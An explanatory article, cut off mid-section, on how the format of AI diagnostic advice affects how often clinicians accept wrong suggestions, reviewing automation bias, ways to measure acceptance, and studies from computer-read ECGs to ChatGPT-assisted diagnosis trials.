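# How the form of AI diagnostic advice affects whether clinicians accept wrong suggestions

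## Wrong AI suggestions, forms of advice, and how acceptance is counted

Diagnostic decision support is software that suggests one or more diagnoses to a clinician, who makes the final decision. Many current systems run on large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text that can write out reasons for their suggestions. Some suggestions are wrong, and clinicians accept some of these. Researchers measure how often this happens by giving clinicians cases with known answers and advice that is sometimes wrong. More recent studies test whether the form of the advice matters, comparing how readily clinicians accept a wrong diagnosis when it stands alone, heads a list of alternatives, or follows an argument for it.

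### One patient, three forms of advice

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment with 101 radiologists. It used the case of a 59-year-old woman who came to an emergency department after four days of pain and inflammation in her right eye, which had been blind for several years. An MRI showed a mass in the eye socket, and scans of her chest and abdomen showed many liver masses, swollen lymph nodes and hardened patches in the vertebrae. The correct diagnosis is uveal melanoma, a cancer that starts in the pigmented middle layer of the eye. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to list and explain possible diagnoses, and it ranked metastatic carcinoma first, which would mean the mass had probably spread from a tumour elsewhere.

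A radiologist with that suggestion on her screen has to accept it, reject it or keep looking. The same mistake could reach her in three forms:

- A single diagnosis. One or two sentences name metastatic carcinoma and give no reasons, or merely repeat the case description.
- A ranked list. Metastatic carcinoma comes first, then orbital lymphoma, orbital pseudotumor (an inflammation that looks like a tumour), orbital sarcoma and sarcoidosis, each with a short remark on how well it fits. Melanoma is not on the list.
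- A step-by-step explanation, which the papers call chain-of-thought. The text argues that the liver masses and lymph nodes point to widespread cancer, that such cancers often reach the spine, that the eye mass could be one more deposit, and so arrives at metastatic carcinoma.

Only the list is GPT-4's real output. The other two are invented examples that keep the error the same. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to reason step by step about this patient, it correctly diagnosed metastatic ocular melanoma. So changing the format can change the content of the advice as well as its appearance, which complicates any experiment that compares formats.

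The ranked list is modeled on the differential diagnosis, the set of conditions that could explain a patient's findings. Clinicians draw one up to avoid settling on a single diagnosis too soon.

### Errors, biases and reliance

A clinician makes a commission error by following wrong advice, as when the radiologist writes down metastatic carcinoma because the software wrongly proposed it. An omission error is missing something because the system did not point it out. For example, breast-screening software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, and a reader may miss a tumour because the software left it unmarked.

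*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment that produced both errors. In it, 120 senior medical students prescribed for nine simulated patients, each with one dangerous drug among the medicines to be ordered. When the software gave no alert for the dangerous drug and a false alert for a safe one, the students left out the safe drug in 64.3% of scenarios, compared with 7.4% when they worked without alerts. They missed the dangerous drug in 77.8% of scenarios, compared with 49.1% without alerts.

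Researchers often attribute such errors to automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence, including one's own judgement. Mosier and colleagues, who studied pilots, defined it as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software). Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, define it as the tendency to over-rely on automation. The literature does not clearly separate this tendency from the events it is used to explain. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, uses "automation bias" to mean an actual change to a less correct answer after computer input.

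*Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes mammogram readers who made more errors on some cases with software than without it, an effect that could occur even when readers openly mistrusted the tool. The paper suggests several explanations. One is that false prompts take up time and attention, so the reader searches less of the image. Another is that a reader who expects a prompt for anything serious starts to require stronger signs before acting without one. In the first case, the reader misses more even though she is not deferring to the software. Alberdi and colleagues therefore distrust terms like "complacency" and "over-reliance", which place blame on the operator before anyone has looked for the cause. Their examples concern omission errors, but the same caution applies to experiments that count how often clinicians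 accept wrong advice, because automation bias is only one possible explanation for those counts.

Anchoring means staying too close to the first diagnosis one considers, whoever or whatever proposed it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) lists it among the characteristic errors of unaided clinicians, along with premature closure, or ending the search too early. A radiologist who thinks of carcinoma at first glance, and then explains away the years of blindness in that one eye, has anchored on her own idea. If she sees the software's suggestion before forming her own idea, she may anchor on that instead, and to an observer her answer would look just like automation bias.

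Over-reliance is the hardest of these terms to define. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and found no agreed way to measure it. In what they call the traditional view, anyone who accepts incorrect advice over-relies. A stricter view, which dates from 2023, counts only people who had the right answer and gave it up. If a radiologist accepts a wrong suggestion of metastatic carcinoma but would have made the same diagnosis unaided, the traditional view counts her as over-reliant, although the advice did not change her diagnosis. A sensible middle position counts only cases in which the advice is wrong and the clinician could have done better without it. Applying this definition requires some knowledge of what clinicians do unaided.

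### How the experiments work

Most of these experiments use vignettes, which are short written patient cases, often with images. The researchers know the correct diagnosis for each case. Clinicians read the cases, see advice on some or all of them, and answer.

Some teams create wrong advice for their studies. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study with mostly nurse participants, used ChatGPT to draft fictional patients and deliberately incorrect recommendations. A physician then checked that each recommendation was right or wrong as intended. Other teams, including Spitzer and colleagues, use a model's real output and leave its mistakes in.

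When researchers design the wrong suggestions, they can show every participant the same mistake and vary only its form. But an invented error may be easier or harder to spot than the errors models make. Using a model's real errors avoids that problem, but the model may fail on the same patients clinicians also misdiagnose, and it may fail on different patients in each format, as GPT-4 did with the eye tumour.

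Researchers also need answers given without advice for comparison. They can randomize clinicians to work with or without advice, or ask each clinician for an answer both before and after the advice. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked before and after. Twenty also recruited lay people or crowd workers, so much of this way of measuring acceptance developed outside medicine. Asking twice shows who changed their mind, but it also makes people commit to an answer before they see any advice, which may affect how they treat the advice. Using separate groups avoids that commitment, but it gives only group totals, so researchers cannot tell which of the advised clinicians would have been right alone.

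### Three measures

Adherence is the share of cases in which the clinician's final diagnosis matches the AI's. For wrong advice:

*Adherence to wrong advice = final diagnoses that match the AI's wrong diagnosis ÷ all final diagnoses in cases with wrong advice*

This is the easiest figure to collect and the easiest to misread. Some clinicians would have made the same mistake unprompted, and, as Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, point out, without a measure of unaided performance nobody can separate reliance from an outcome that would have occurred anyway. Excess acceptance makes the correction:

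*Excess acceptance = adherence to wrong advice − share of unaided clinicians who give that same wrong diagnosis*

In a hypothetical example, 40% of clinicians who see a wrong suggestion give it as their diagnosis, while 15% of those who see no advice make the same wrong diagnosis. Excess acceptance is the difference, 25 percentage points, which can be attributed to the advice. The calculation subtracts the rate of that particular wrong diagnosis among unaided clinicians, not their overall error rate, because most of their errors may be different ones.

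When each clinician answers twice, researchers can also count correct answers lost to the AI:

*Harmful switch rate = correct first answers changed to the AI's wrong diagnosis ÷ all correct first answers in cases with wrong advice*

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) applies the same test to pathologists. It counts a case as harm from adoption only if the unassisted diagnosis was right, the displayed prediction was wrong, and the pathologist adopted that prediction. It counts cases separately if the unassisted diagnosis and the prediction were both wrong and the final diagnosis stayed wrong.

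The three measures can come apart on the same data. Suppose 100 clinicians answer the invented case before and after the wrong suggestion:

| First answer | Clinicians | Of these, give the AI's wrong diagnosis after the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 12 |
| Already the AI's wrong diagnosis | 15 | 15 |
| Some other wrong diagnosis | 35 | 13 |
| All | 100 | 40 |

Adherence is still 40% and excess acceptance is still 25 points. The harmful switch rate is 12 out of 50, or 24%. The other 13 converts replaced one wrong diagnosis with another, so if nobody else changes their diagnosis, accuracy drops from 50% to 38%, which is 12 points rather than 25. Replacing one wrong diagnosis with another may still matter for some patients, because the two could lead to different treatment.

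Relative self-reliance is a common measure related to the harmful switch rate. Casolin and colleagues give its formula as the share of people who keep their answer among those who start out correct and then receive wrong advice. With only two possible answers, this would be exactly one minus the harmful switch rate, but diagnosis has many, so a clinician can abandon a correct answer for one that neither she nor the AI had proposed. She can also abandon it when the AI agreed with her. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* covers 1,300 image assessments, in which 46 correct first diagnoses became wrong after AI support. In 33 of the 46, the first diagnosis had matched the AI's, so at most 13 can count as harmful switches. Looser measures do not show whether the physician moved to the AI's answer or to another. One example is the "misleading rate" in *Human-AI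 Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), the fraction of initially correct diagnoses that physicians overturned incorrectly.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomized simulation, shows why the unaided rate matters. Some physicians saw the AI's suggestion, while for others the software generated one but did not display it. When the suggestion was wrong, physicians who saw it gave it as their first diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%). Physicians who could not see it gave the matching wrong diagnosis in 19 of 47 (40.4%). The raw 56.9% therefore overstates how often the software misled physicians. The difference between the groups was 16.5 percentage points, under a third of the raw figure, and was not statistically significant (P = .09).

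That last detail points to a standing weakness of excess acceptance. It is a difference between two percentages, and its uncertainty combines the uncertainty of both. For independent answers the 95% margin is roughly

*1.96 × √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]*

where p₁ and p₂ are the advised and unaided rates and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of answers. With 100 clinicians in each group, the 25 points of the invented case carry a margin of about 12 points either way. With 25 in each group the margin is about 24, and the data would be compatible with almost no effect. Real margins are usually wider, because each clinician contributes several answers and those resemble one another. Many studies skip the comparison altogether: Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed the field and found few that reported the statistical significance of automation bias against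 a control condition.

Papers on reliance often report other measures that combine responses to right and wrong advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines two of them. The agreement fraction is the share of all decisions that match the system's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the system's answer. If the system is usually right, high values of either mostly reflect agreement with correct advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some studies only compare people's accuracy with AI to their accuracy alone. In that comparison, gains from right advice can hide losses from wrong advice. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, corrections outweighed harmful changes for every attending physician, and an accuracy score would have shown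 only the net gain.

The rate at which clinicians accept wrong advice means little without the rate at which they accept correct advice. A clinician who ignores all advice has an excess acceptance of zero, but gets no benefit from the software when it is right. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore separates how often a person follows recommendations from how well that person judges when to follow them.

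### When the advice is a list

All of these formulas assume that the AI gave one diagnosis. If it gave a list of five, researchers also need a rule for which answers count as adherence. A first-item rule counts a clinician's final answer only if it matches the diagnosis at the top of the list, while an any-item rule counts a match with any of the five.

Which lists count as wrong depends on the rule. The list for the woman with the eye tumour is wrong under both rules because it doesn't include melanoma. Spitzer and colleagues generated lists of five diagnoses for 20 patients. The correct diagnosis came first in 13 lists (65% top-1 accuracy) and appeared anywhere in 16 (80% top-5 accuracy). The second figure is also the lists' coverage, the share of cases in which the advice contains the correct diagnosis. Seven lists were therefore wrong by the first-item rule and four by the any-item rule.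 The three lists that were wrong only by the first-item rule had the correct diagnosis in second place, so a radiologist who chose it was overriding wrong advice under that rule but following correct advice under the any-item rule.

The rule also determines which clinicians count as having accepted a wrong list, and this can reverse a comparison between formats. In the invented case, 40% of clinicians accept a wrong single diagnosis. Another group sees a list with the same diagnosis at the top and four more wrong ones below. In that group, 30% give the top item and a further 15% give one of the other four. Among unaided clinicians, 15% give the top item and 12% give one of the other four.

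| Advice and rule | Adherence | Unaided rate | Excess acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 40% | 15% | 25 points |
| List, first item | 30% | 15% | 15 points |
| List, any item | 45% | 27% | 18 points |

In raw adherence, the list looks safer than the single diagnosis under the first-item rule but more dangerous under the any-item rule. After subtracting the matching unaided rate, the list has the lower rate under both rules. The any-item count is inflated because five diagnoses include more of the mistakes that clinicians make on their own. The first-item count is too low because a clinician who picks the second diagnosis on a wrong list is counted as having resisted the advice, even if she would never have thought of that diagnosis herself. The results could differ with other numbers, so a comparison of formats should report both rules, each with its own unaided rate.

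Acceptance rates can differ widely depending on whether choosing any diagnosis on the AI's list counts as acceptance or only choosing the top-ranked one. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, cites a set of 102,059 virtual primary care encounters in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2% of the time and the top-ranked one 60.9% of the time. Both figures cover right and wrong advice together, and the 23-point difference between them comes entirely from the counting rule.

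When clinicians type their answers freely, as the radiologists did in the experiment with the eye tumour, coders have to judge whether each answer matches the AI's suggestion. For example, they must decide whether "metastatic cancer" is the same answer as "metastatic carcinoma" or could also mean a melanoma that has spread. When the AI gives a list and the any-item rule applies, coders compare each answer with five names instead of one.

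## How often clinicians accept a wrong suggestion, and whether it matters that a machine made it

Machines that record electrocardiograms (tracings of the heart's electrical activity) have long printed their own interpretation beside the tracing, usually a single short diagnosis with no reasons. Because these interpretations are sometimes wrong, researchers could measure how wrong machine advice affects doctors well before chatbots were available.

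### Computer-read electrocardiograms

In *Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error*, Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003) had internal medicine residents read electrocardiograms in two randomly ordered periods, one with the computer's interpretation and one without.

| Computer's interpretation | Findings residents got right without seeing it | Findings they got right after seeing it |
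|---|---|---|
| Correct | 53.1% | 68.1% |
| Wrong | 56.7% | 48.3% |

The drop from 56.7% to 48.3% was not statistically significant, so on accuracy alone the wrong interpretations look fairly harmless. They look worse once one counts how often the residents made the computer's particular mistake. Without the computer they made it 34.6% of the time, and with the wrong interpretation in front of them 67.7% of the time. Excess acceptance was therefore 33 percentage points, and about half of the raw 67.7% would have happened anyway. (The accuracy and agreement figures have different denominators, so one cannot add them up or subtract one from the other.)

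Wrong advice can also do harm by changing the treatment clinicians recommend, even when it barely changes their diagnosis. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, Southern and Arnsten (2009) gave 105 internal and emergency medicine residents a brief case and an electrocardiogram, with or without an erroneous computer interpretation, at their teaching conferences. The two groups interpreted the tracing in much the same way. But 30% of the residents who had seen the computer's error recommended revascularization, a procedure to restore blood flow through a blocked artery, compared with 10% of the others. Even among residents who agreed that the tracing showed ischemia (too little blood reaching the heart muscle), the figures were 54% and 25%. Perhaps the computer's interpretation made them surer of something they already suspected. Southern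 and Arnsten used only one electrocardiogram, so the size of the gap may be specific to that patient. Still, most experiments on AI advice count only final diagnoses and would have missed this effect.

The same kind of error also reaches patients in ordinary practice. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* covers 988 patients in one Swedish region whose electrocardiogram software had diagnosed one of these two rhythm disorders. The software was wrong about 89 of them. Primary care physicians left 36 of the 89 errors (40%) uncorrected, and 12 patients were given anticoagulant drugs they should not have had. The 40% is an adherence rate, and without a rate for physicians working unaided to subtract from it, we can't tell how many of these errors the software caused. But it does come from doctors treating real patients.

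### The same advice under two labels

None of this shows that wrong advice has more influence because it comes from a computer. Wrong advice from a senior colleague might have had as much effect. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested that possibility in *Do as AI say*. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant reviewed the same eight patient cases, each with a chest X-ray, a short history, and advice that listed findings and a primary diagnosis.

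The advice was correct for six of the patients and wrong for two, whom the researchers chose at random. The wrong advice included plausible findings to support the wrong diagnosis. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some physicians that it came from "CHEST-AI", a deep-learning model, and others that it came from "Dr. S. Johnson", an experienced radiologist. Each physician saw only one of these labels. The researchers described both sources as having a performance record on par with experts in the field.

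The physicians then rated the advice and stated whether they agreed with the diagnosis. Gaube and colleagues report how far accuracy dropped with wrong advice (40.10 points for radiologists, 37.53 for the others), and how many physicians accepted both wrong suggestions or neither. Since everyone saw exactly two, the remaining physicians must have accepted one, and the other rates follow by arithmetic:

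| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Scored correct, with correct advice | 90.5% | 75.3% |
| Scored correct, with wrong advice | 50.4% | 37.8% |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | 49.6% | 62.2% |
| Accepted both wrong diagnoses | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| Accepted neither | 28.3% | 17.3% |

So radiologists accepted about half of the wrong diagnoses, and the less specialised physicians accepted more than three in five. When the advice was wrong, Gaube and colleagues counted any disagreement with it as a correct diagnosis, even if the physician's own diagnosis was also wrong. The 50.4% is therefore a rejection rate, and true accuracy must have been the same or lower.

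The question format may also have raised acceptance a little, because agreeing took one click and disagreeing meant supplying an alternative. The experiment had no group without advice, and some physicians would surely have reached the wrong diagnosis alone, particularly on X-rays whose abnormality lay behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where readers often miss things. On two cases of that type, the gap between correct and wrong advice was large. Excess acceptance among radiologists was therefore probably below 50 points, but it can't be estimated from this experiment.

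The labels affected what the radiologists thought of the advice. Ratings ran from 1 to 7, and the regression estimates put each combination at the following distance from correct advice with the AI label:

| Advice and label | Radiologists | Internal and emergency physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, AI | 0 (reference) | 0 (reference) |
| Correct, human radiologist | +0.53 | +0.22 |
| Wrong, AI | −1.00 | −0.40 |
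| Wrong, human radiologist | −0.62 | −0.30 |

Radiologists rated the advice lower when it was labelled as coming from an AI. The other physicians' ratings did not differ significantly between the labels, and these physicians were also much worse at telling wrong advice from correct. But Gaube and colleagues found that the label had no significant effect on the final diagnosis in either group.

Other experiments show a similar gap between opinion and behaviour. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* found that participants, mostly nurses, reported less trust in the incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them. The same paper describes a 2025 experiment by Küper and colleagues in which 223 dermatologists mostly kept their own judgement and relied on the AI more when it was right. The acceptance rate therefore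 depends on the task, the people and how easy the error is to check. It can also exceed one half. Sánchez reports that in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, even very experienced readers rated fewer than half of the images correctly when a purported AI product gave the wrong category.

### Errors placed in ChatGPT's advice

The advice a physician now gets from a chatbot is quite different from a fixed label on an X-ray. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial with advice from ChatGPT-4o, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, which *NEJM AI* published in 2026. If training protects physicians from accepting wrong suggestions, it should have protected the 44 participants, who were physicians in Pakistan and had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts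 and how to evaluate the output critically.

Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, for a total of 264 cases. The 22 physicians in the control group could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, while the 22 in the treatment group could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Everyone could also use conventional reference sources. Consulting the advice was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

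The trial's registry entry, which Syfrah (2025) reproduces, describes the advice physicians saw as ChatGPT-4o's differential diagnoses of the six vignettes, with inaccurate information introduced into three. The advice therefore listed several possible conditions, closer in format to a ranked list than to a single diagnosis. A fuller copy of the entry, MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, adds that the errors were to be "subtle yet clinically significant" and that trained doctors should be able to identify them. An earlier registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), describes the flawed information as generated by the language model, which suggests that the researchers had ChatGPT write the errors.

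None of these entries includes an example, so a reader cannot tell whether the researchers put a wrong condition at the top and left the correct one lower down, removed the correct one altogether, or kept the list and falsified the findings that supported it. The difference matters because a physician could find the correct diagnosis by reading further down the list, but would have to think of it herself if it had been removed.

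The main outcome was a composite score for how well physicians named three leading diagnoses, gave findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each came from.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
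| Most likely diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The intervals come from the preprint. The registered scoring gave 18 points for the best answer on the most likely diagnosis and 9 for a reasonable alternative, so the second row is strictly an average mark, not a share of correct answers. The standard deviations of 42.5 and 28.9 points are almost exactly what all-or-nothing marking would produce, so half marks must have been rare and the two measures are nearly the same in practice. The earlier registration gave only two points for the top diagnosis. The change to 18 made the composite score depend far more on that one answer, so the two rows are not really independent evidence.

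The averages also understate the effect of a single piece of wrong advice, because they cover all six cases and the treatment group saw errors in only three. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the unadjusted gap of 14.4 points in the most likely diagnosis was about 29 points in the cases with errors. Physicians who never opened the advice reduce the average effect further. However, a lost mark does not prove that a physician copied ChatGPT's error, since bad advice could also have confused her into a different wrong answer or used up time. Qazi and colleagues measured the damage to performance, which is more useful to a hospital than adherence, but it is not an acceptance rate and is not comparable to Gaube's 49.6%.

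### Whether the trial shows automation bias

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) object to the trial's conclusion. They argue that the result does not isolate automation bias, because wrong information harms diagnostic reasoning whoever supplies it. They are right about the design. Both groups had ChatGPT-4o and differed only in whether the text contained errors, so the 14-point difference measures the effect of the errors. The physicians might have lost as many points if the same text had come in a referral letter from a respected colleague.

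The objection has a reasonable mechanism. Gaube and colleagues suggest that clinicians anchor on the proposed diagnosis and then look mainly for features that fit it. Anchoring does not require the suggestion to come from a machine. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging*, a review, describes an experiment in which physicians were better at accepting correct diagnostic suggestions than at rejecting incorrect ones, and gives much the same explanation. The review does not identify who made the suggestions, so the experiment is consistent with the objection but does not test it.

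Gaube's experiment tested whether the source matters by labelling advice as coming from either Dr. S. Johnson or CHEST-AI. Physicians followed wrong advice under both labels, and the difference between the two was not significant. At first sight, this settles the question in favour of Zwaan and colleagues. Most of the effect of the wrong advice in that experiment cannot have depended on physicians believing that it came from a machine.

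However, the data do not support a claim stronger than "most". The regression estimates imply that the odds of rejecting a wrong diagnosis differed between the labels by a factor of about 1.4, both among radiologists and among the other physicians. If physicians accept about half of wrong diagnoses, that is a difference of roughly 8 percentage points. For radiologists, the 95% interval runs from about 4 points in the opposite direction to about 19 points. Assuming that Gaube and colleagues coded the labels as they did for the ratings, the estimates lean towards physicians accepting wrong advice more readily when it was labelled as coming from AI. Neither result is significant alone, and the true effect may well be zero. But the experiment has not shown that the source is irrelevant, because it cannot exclude a difference of 19 points.

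The labels deliberately described both sources as performing at expert level, so the comparison removed any difference in how competent physicians assume machines and colleagues to be. In a hospital, that assumption could be a large part of why someone defers to software or refuses to. The advice was also the same terse text under both labels. Sánchez raises the concern that generative models make automation bias more likely, because fluent and assured language conveys more confidence than the output warrants, but notes that none of the reviewed studies tested this directly. Gaube's experiment did not test it either, since CHEST-AI did not write like a chatbot.

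The trial's second weakness, which gets less attention but is arguably worse, is that it had no group working without ChatGPT. The control group's 84.9% may include a gain from correct advice, in which case part of the difference between the groups is lost help and only the rest is harm. If these physicians would have scored 79% alone, for instance, the errors lowered their scores by less than 6 points, and the remaining 6 are help that the control group got and the treatment group missed. Tsai and colleagues could separate harm from lost help because their residents also read tracings with no computer interpretation.

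A trial would need two more groups to answer both complaints. One group would read the same recommendations, errors included, but be told that an experienced physician wrote them. Comparing this group with the ChatGPT group would show how much of the damage depends on attributing the advice to a machine. The other group would work through the six vignettes with conventional resources only. Comparing it with either of the advised groups on the flawed cases would show how much damage the wrong recommendations do in total. Varying the claimed competence of the two sources would also help, since presenting them as equally competent is artificial.

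Such a trial would have to be much larger than Qazi's, whose treatment group produced 66 answers to flawed cases. If the acceptance rate is near one half, researchers need about 390 such answers in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point difference between two sources. With three flawed cases per physician, that means at least 130 physicians in each group.

Whether physicians defer to machines in particular or to any confident wrong diagnosis matters mainly for choosing a remedy. A patient with the wrong diagnosis is just as badly off either way, and comparisons between formats remain largely valid because every group in them sees advice from a machine and only its form changes. If physicians defer to machines as such, teaching them about the weaknesses of language models should help. If any confident wrong diagnosis does the harm, it would make more sense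 to protect the physician's own first impression or prompt her to look for contrary evidence. The 20-hour course did not prevent the loss in Qazi's trial, but without an untrained group, nobody can tell whether the course reduced it. The team has since tried another remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026).

### When outcomes contradict the machine

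All of these physicians had to spot the error from the case itself. In practice, they might also begin to doubt the software after seeing outcomes, such as a patient failing to respond. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether outcomes have that corrective effect, using a treatment task rather than a diagnostic one. An AI system wrongly sorted fictitious patients into those who were highly sensitive to a medicine and those who were not, when all were equally sensitive. Professional physicians gave the medicine to a series of these patients and received feedback that could have shown them the sorting was wrong.

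Vinas and colleagues report two experiments with physicians. The medicine was moderately effective for everyone in the first and ineffective for everyone in the second. In both, the physicians generally trusted the AI's classification and struggled to learn from the evidence against it. In the second, they also failed to realise that the medicine didn't work.

That last failure is the more surprising one, but it has a plausible explanation. To discover that a medicine does nothing, a physician has to compare patients who got it with patients who did not. If she believes the label, she will tend to treat the "highly sensitive" patients, see some of them recover, and credit the medicine. As a result, she gathers few untreated cases that could prove her wrong.

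Physicians making diagnoses get different feedback from that in these experiments, and usually less of it. A biopsy can prove a suggestion wrong, which no single recovery or relapse could do in the experiments. But many diagnostic errors are discovered weeks later, in another department, or not at all, and the radiologist who accepted the suggestion may never hear of the error. Vinas and colleagues gave their physicians feedback on the patients they were treating, and the wrong classification still persisted.

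## What clinicians do with a ranked list of possible diagnoses

If feedback seldom arrives in time to expose a wrong suggestion, a ranked list may help by showing clinicians the alternatives from the start. A radiologist who reads five possible diagnoses can see that the first is not the only candidate, which should counter premature closure. The list may also contain the correct diagnosis when its first item is wrong, as three of GPT-4's 20 lists did in the experiment with the eye tumour.

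*Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* (Harada, Katsukura and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the value of considering alternatives with the example of a 50-year-old man who comes to an emergency department with sudden, severe chest pain. His physician mainly suspects reduced blood flow to the heart. If she has also considered a torn aorta and a clot in the lungs, she can change her plan quickly if her main suspicion turns out to be wrong. For novices, the slow step is thinking of possible diagnoses at all, and earlier research links the number they think of to their accuracy.

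The same paper describes two ways a list can fail. Physicians usually pursue about three diagnoses, so they may pass over the correct one on a list of twenty. If the correct one is missing, they have to think of it themselves, and some don't try. Whether lists help therefore depends on how often clinicians choose the correct diagnosis when it is listed, and how often they settle for a listed diagnosis when the correct one is missing.

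### Early diagnostic programs

Ranked lists are an old form of machine advice. Berner, Webster and colleagues (1994), in *Performance of Four Computer-Based Diagnostic Systems*, tested four commercial programs on 105 difficult cases. Each program produced a ranked list that included, on average, about two relevant diagnoses per case that a group of experts had not considered. Such additions are useful, but the study tested only the programs, not physicians using them.

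*Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation* (Friedman, Elstein and Wolf, 1999) tested two programs that rank possible diagnoses, ILIAD and Quick Medical Reference (QMR). The 216 participants came from three academic medical centres, with equal numbers of faculty members, senior residents and fourth-year medical students. For each of nine difficult cases based on real patients, they wrote an ordered list of diagnoses, entered the findings into one of the programs, read its ranked list and then wrote their own list again.

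Participants listed the correct diagnosis in 39.5% of cases before the consultation and 45.4% after it. They added the correct diagnosis in 232 cases and dropped it in 117, which is about 15% of the 764 cases in which they had initially listed it.

The experiment can't establish that wrong advice caused the 117 losses, because it had no control group and people who answer the same question twice sometimes change a good answer simply because they reconsidered it. The counts also don't separate cases in which the program's list lacked the correct diagnosis from cases in which the list included it but the participant misjudged the list. Students gained more than residents and faculty did, and QMR helped more than ILIAD.

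In *Effects of a decision support system on physicians' diagnostic performance* (1999), Berner, Maisiak and Cobbs examined how the quality of the list affects diagnosis. They gave QMR to 108 physicians, mostly internists and family physicians, along with cases sorted by difficulty and by how well the program could handle them. The physicians did better on cases where QMR could supply better information, and were more likely to choose the correct diagnosis when the program displayed it. They could also use a helpful suggestion listed among irrelevant ones, which is encouraging because most items on any list are wrong. But the physicians gave no unaided answers for comparison, so some of the advantage may reflect cases that were easier for both the program and the physicians.

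Berner and Maisiak then looked at what was actually on the screen. For *Clinician performance and prominence of diagnoses displayed by a clinical diagnostic decision support system* (2003), 70 internal medicine residents each diagnosed four difficult cases, first alone and then with QMR, after a few hours of training and two months of access to the program. They could list up to 20 diagnoses. Every correct diagnosis was one that QMR knew and would place among its first 20 suggestions if the resident used it well. The residents saved the last screen they had looked at, which left 272 cases for analysis after eight screens went missing. The paper reports three findings:

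- Residents who were already considering the correct diagnosis were more likely to get QMR to display it prominently, meaning among its first ten suggestions.
- Residents were strongly anchored by the diagnoses they had made before using the program.
- When residents did change their diagnoses, the changes were related to whether the correct diagnosis was among the ten at the top of the screen.

The first result suggests that the list is not an independent second opinion. QMR worked from the clinical findings that the resident chose to enter, and a resident with the right idea presumably entered the ones that mattered. A resident who had already settled on a wrong diagnosis was therefore less likely to see the correct diagnosis near the top of the list, although she needed it more. The same could happen today with a chatbot if a physician describes the patient in a way that leans towards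 her own theory.

The other two findings are compatible, despite seeming contradictory, if residents usually kept their own diagnoses and followed QMR's list when they changed them. However, the relation is only a correlation. Nobody randomized what QMR displayed, so a resident who saw the correct diagnosis in the top ten may also have understood the case better.

### A ten-item list that lacks the answer half the time

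In a later experiment in Japan, physicians could not shape the advice they received. Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021), in *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, used a system that questions patients before they see a doctor, writes up the history and ranks ten possible diagnoses. The system learned from labelled examples and was not a chatbot. The paper on the chest-pain example draws on the same experiment, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

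The participants were 22 physicians at one university hospital: five interns, eight residents and nine attending physicians (those who had finished their specialist training). They read 16 vignettes, each containing the machine-written history and vital signs of a real patient who had needed admission within a day. Half of the physicians also saw the ten-item list. Everyone had two minutes per vignette to write up to three diagnoses, and the answer counted as correct if any of them was right.

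The researchers chose the vignettes so that the list included the correct diagnosis in eight of them and omitted it in the other eight. In one vignette, a 73-year-old woman with fever and a cough had pneumonia, but it was not among the ten suggestions.

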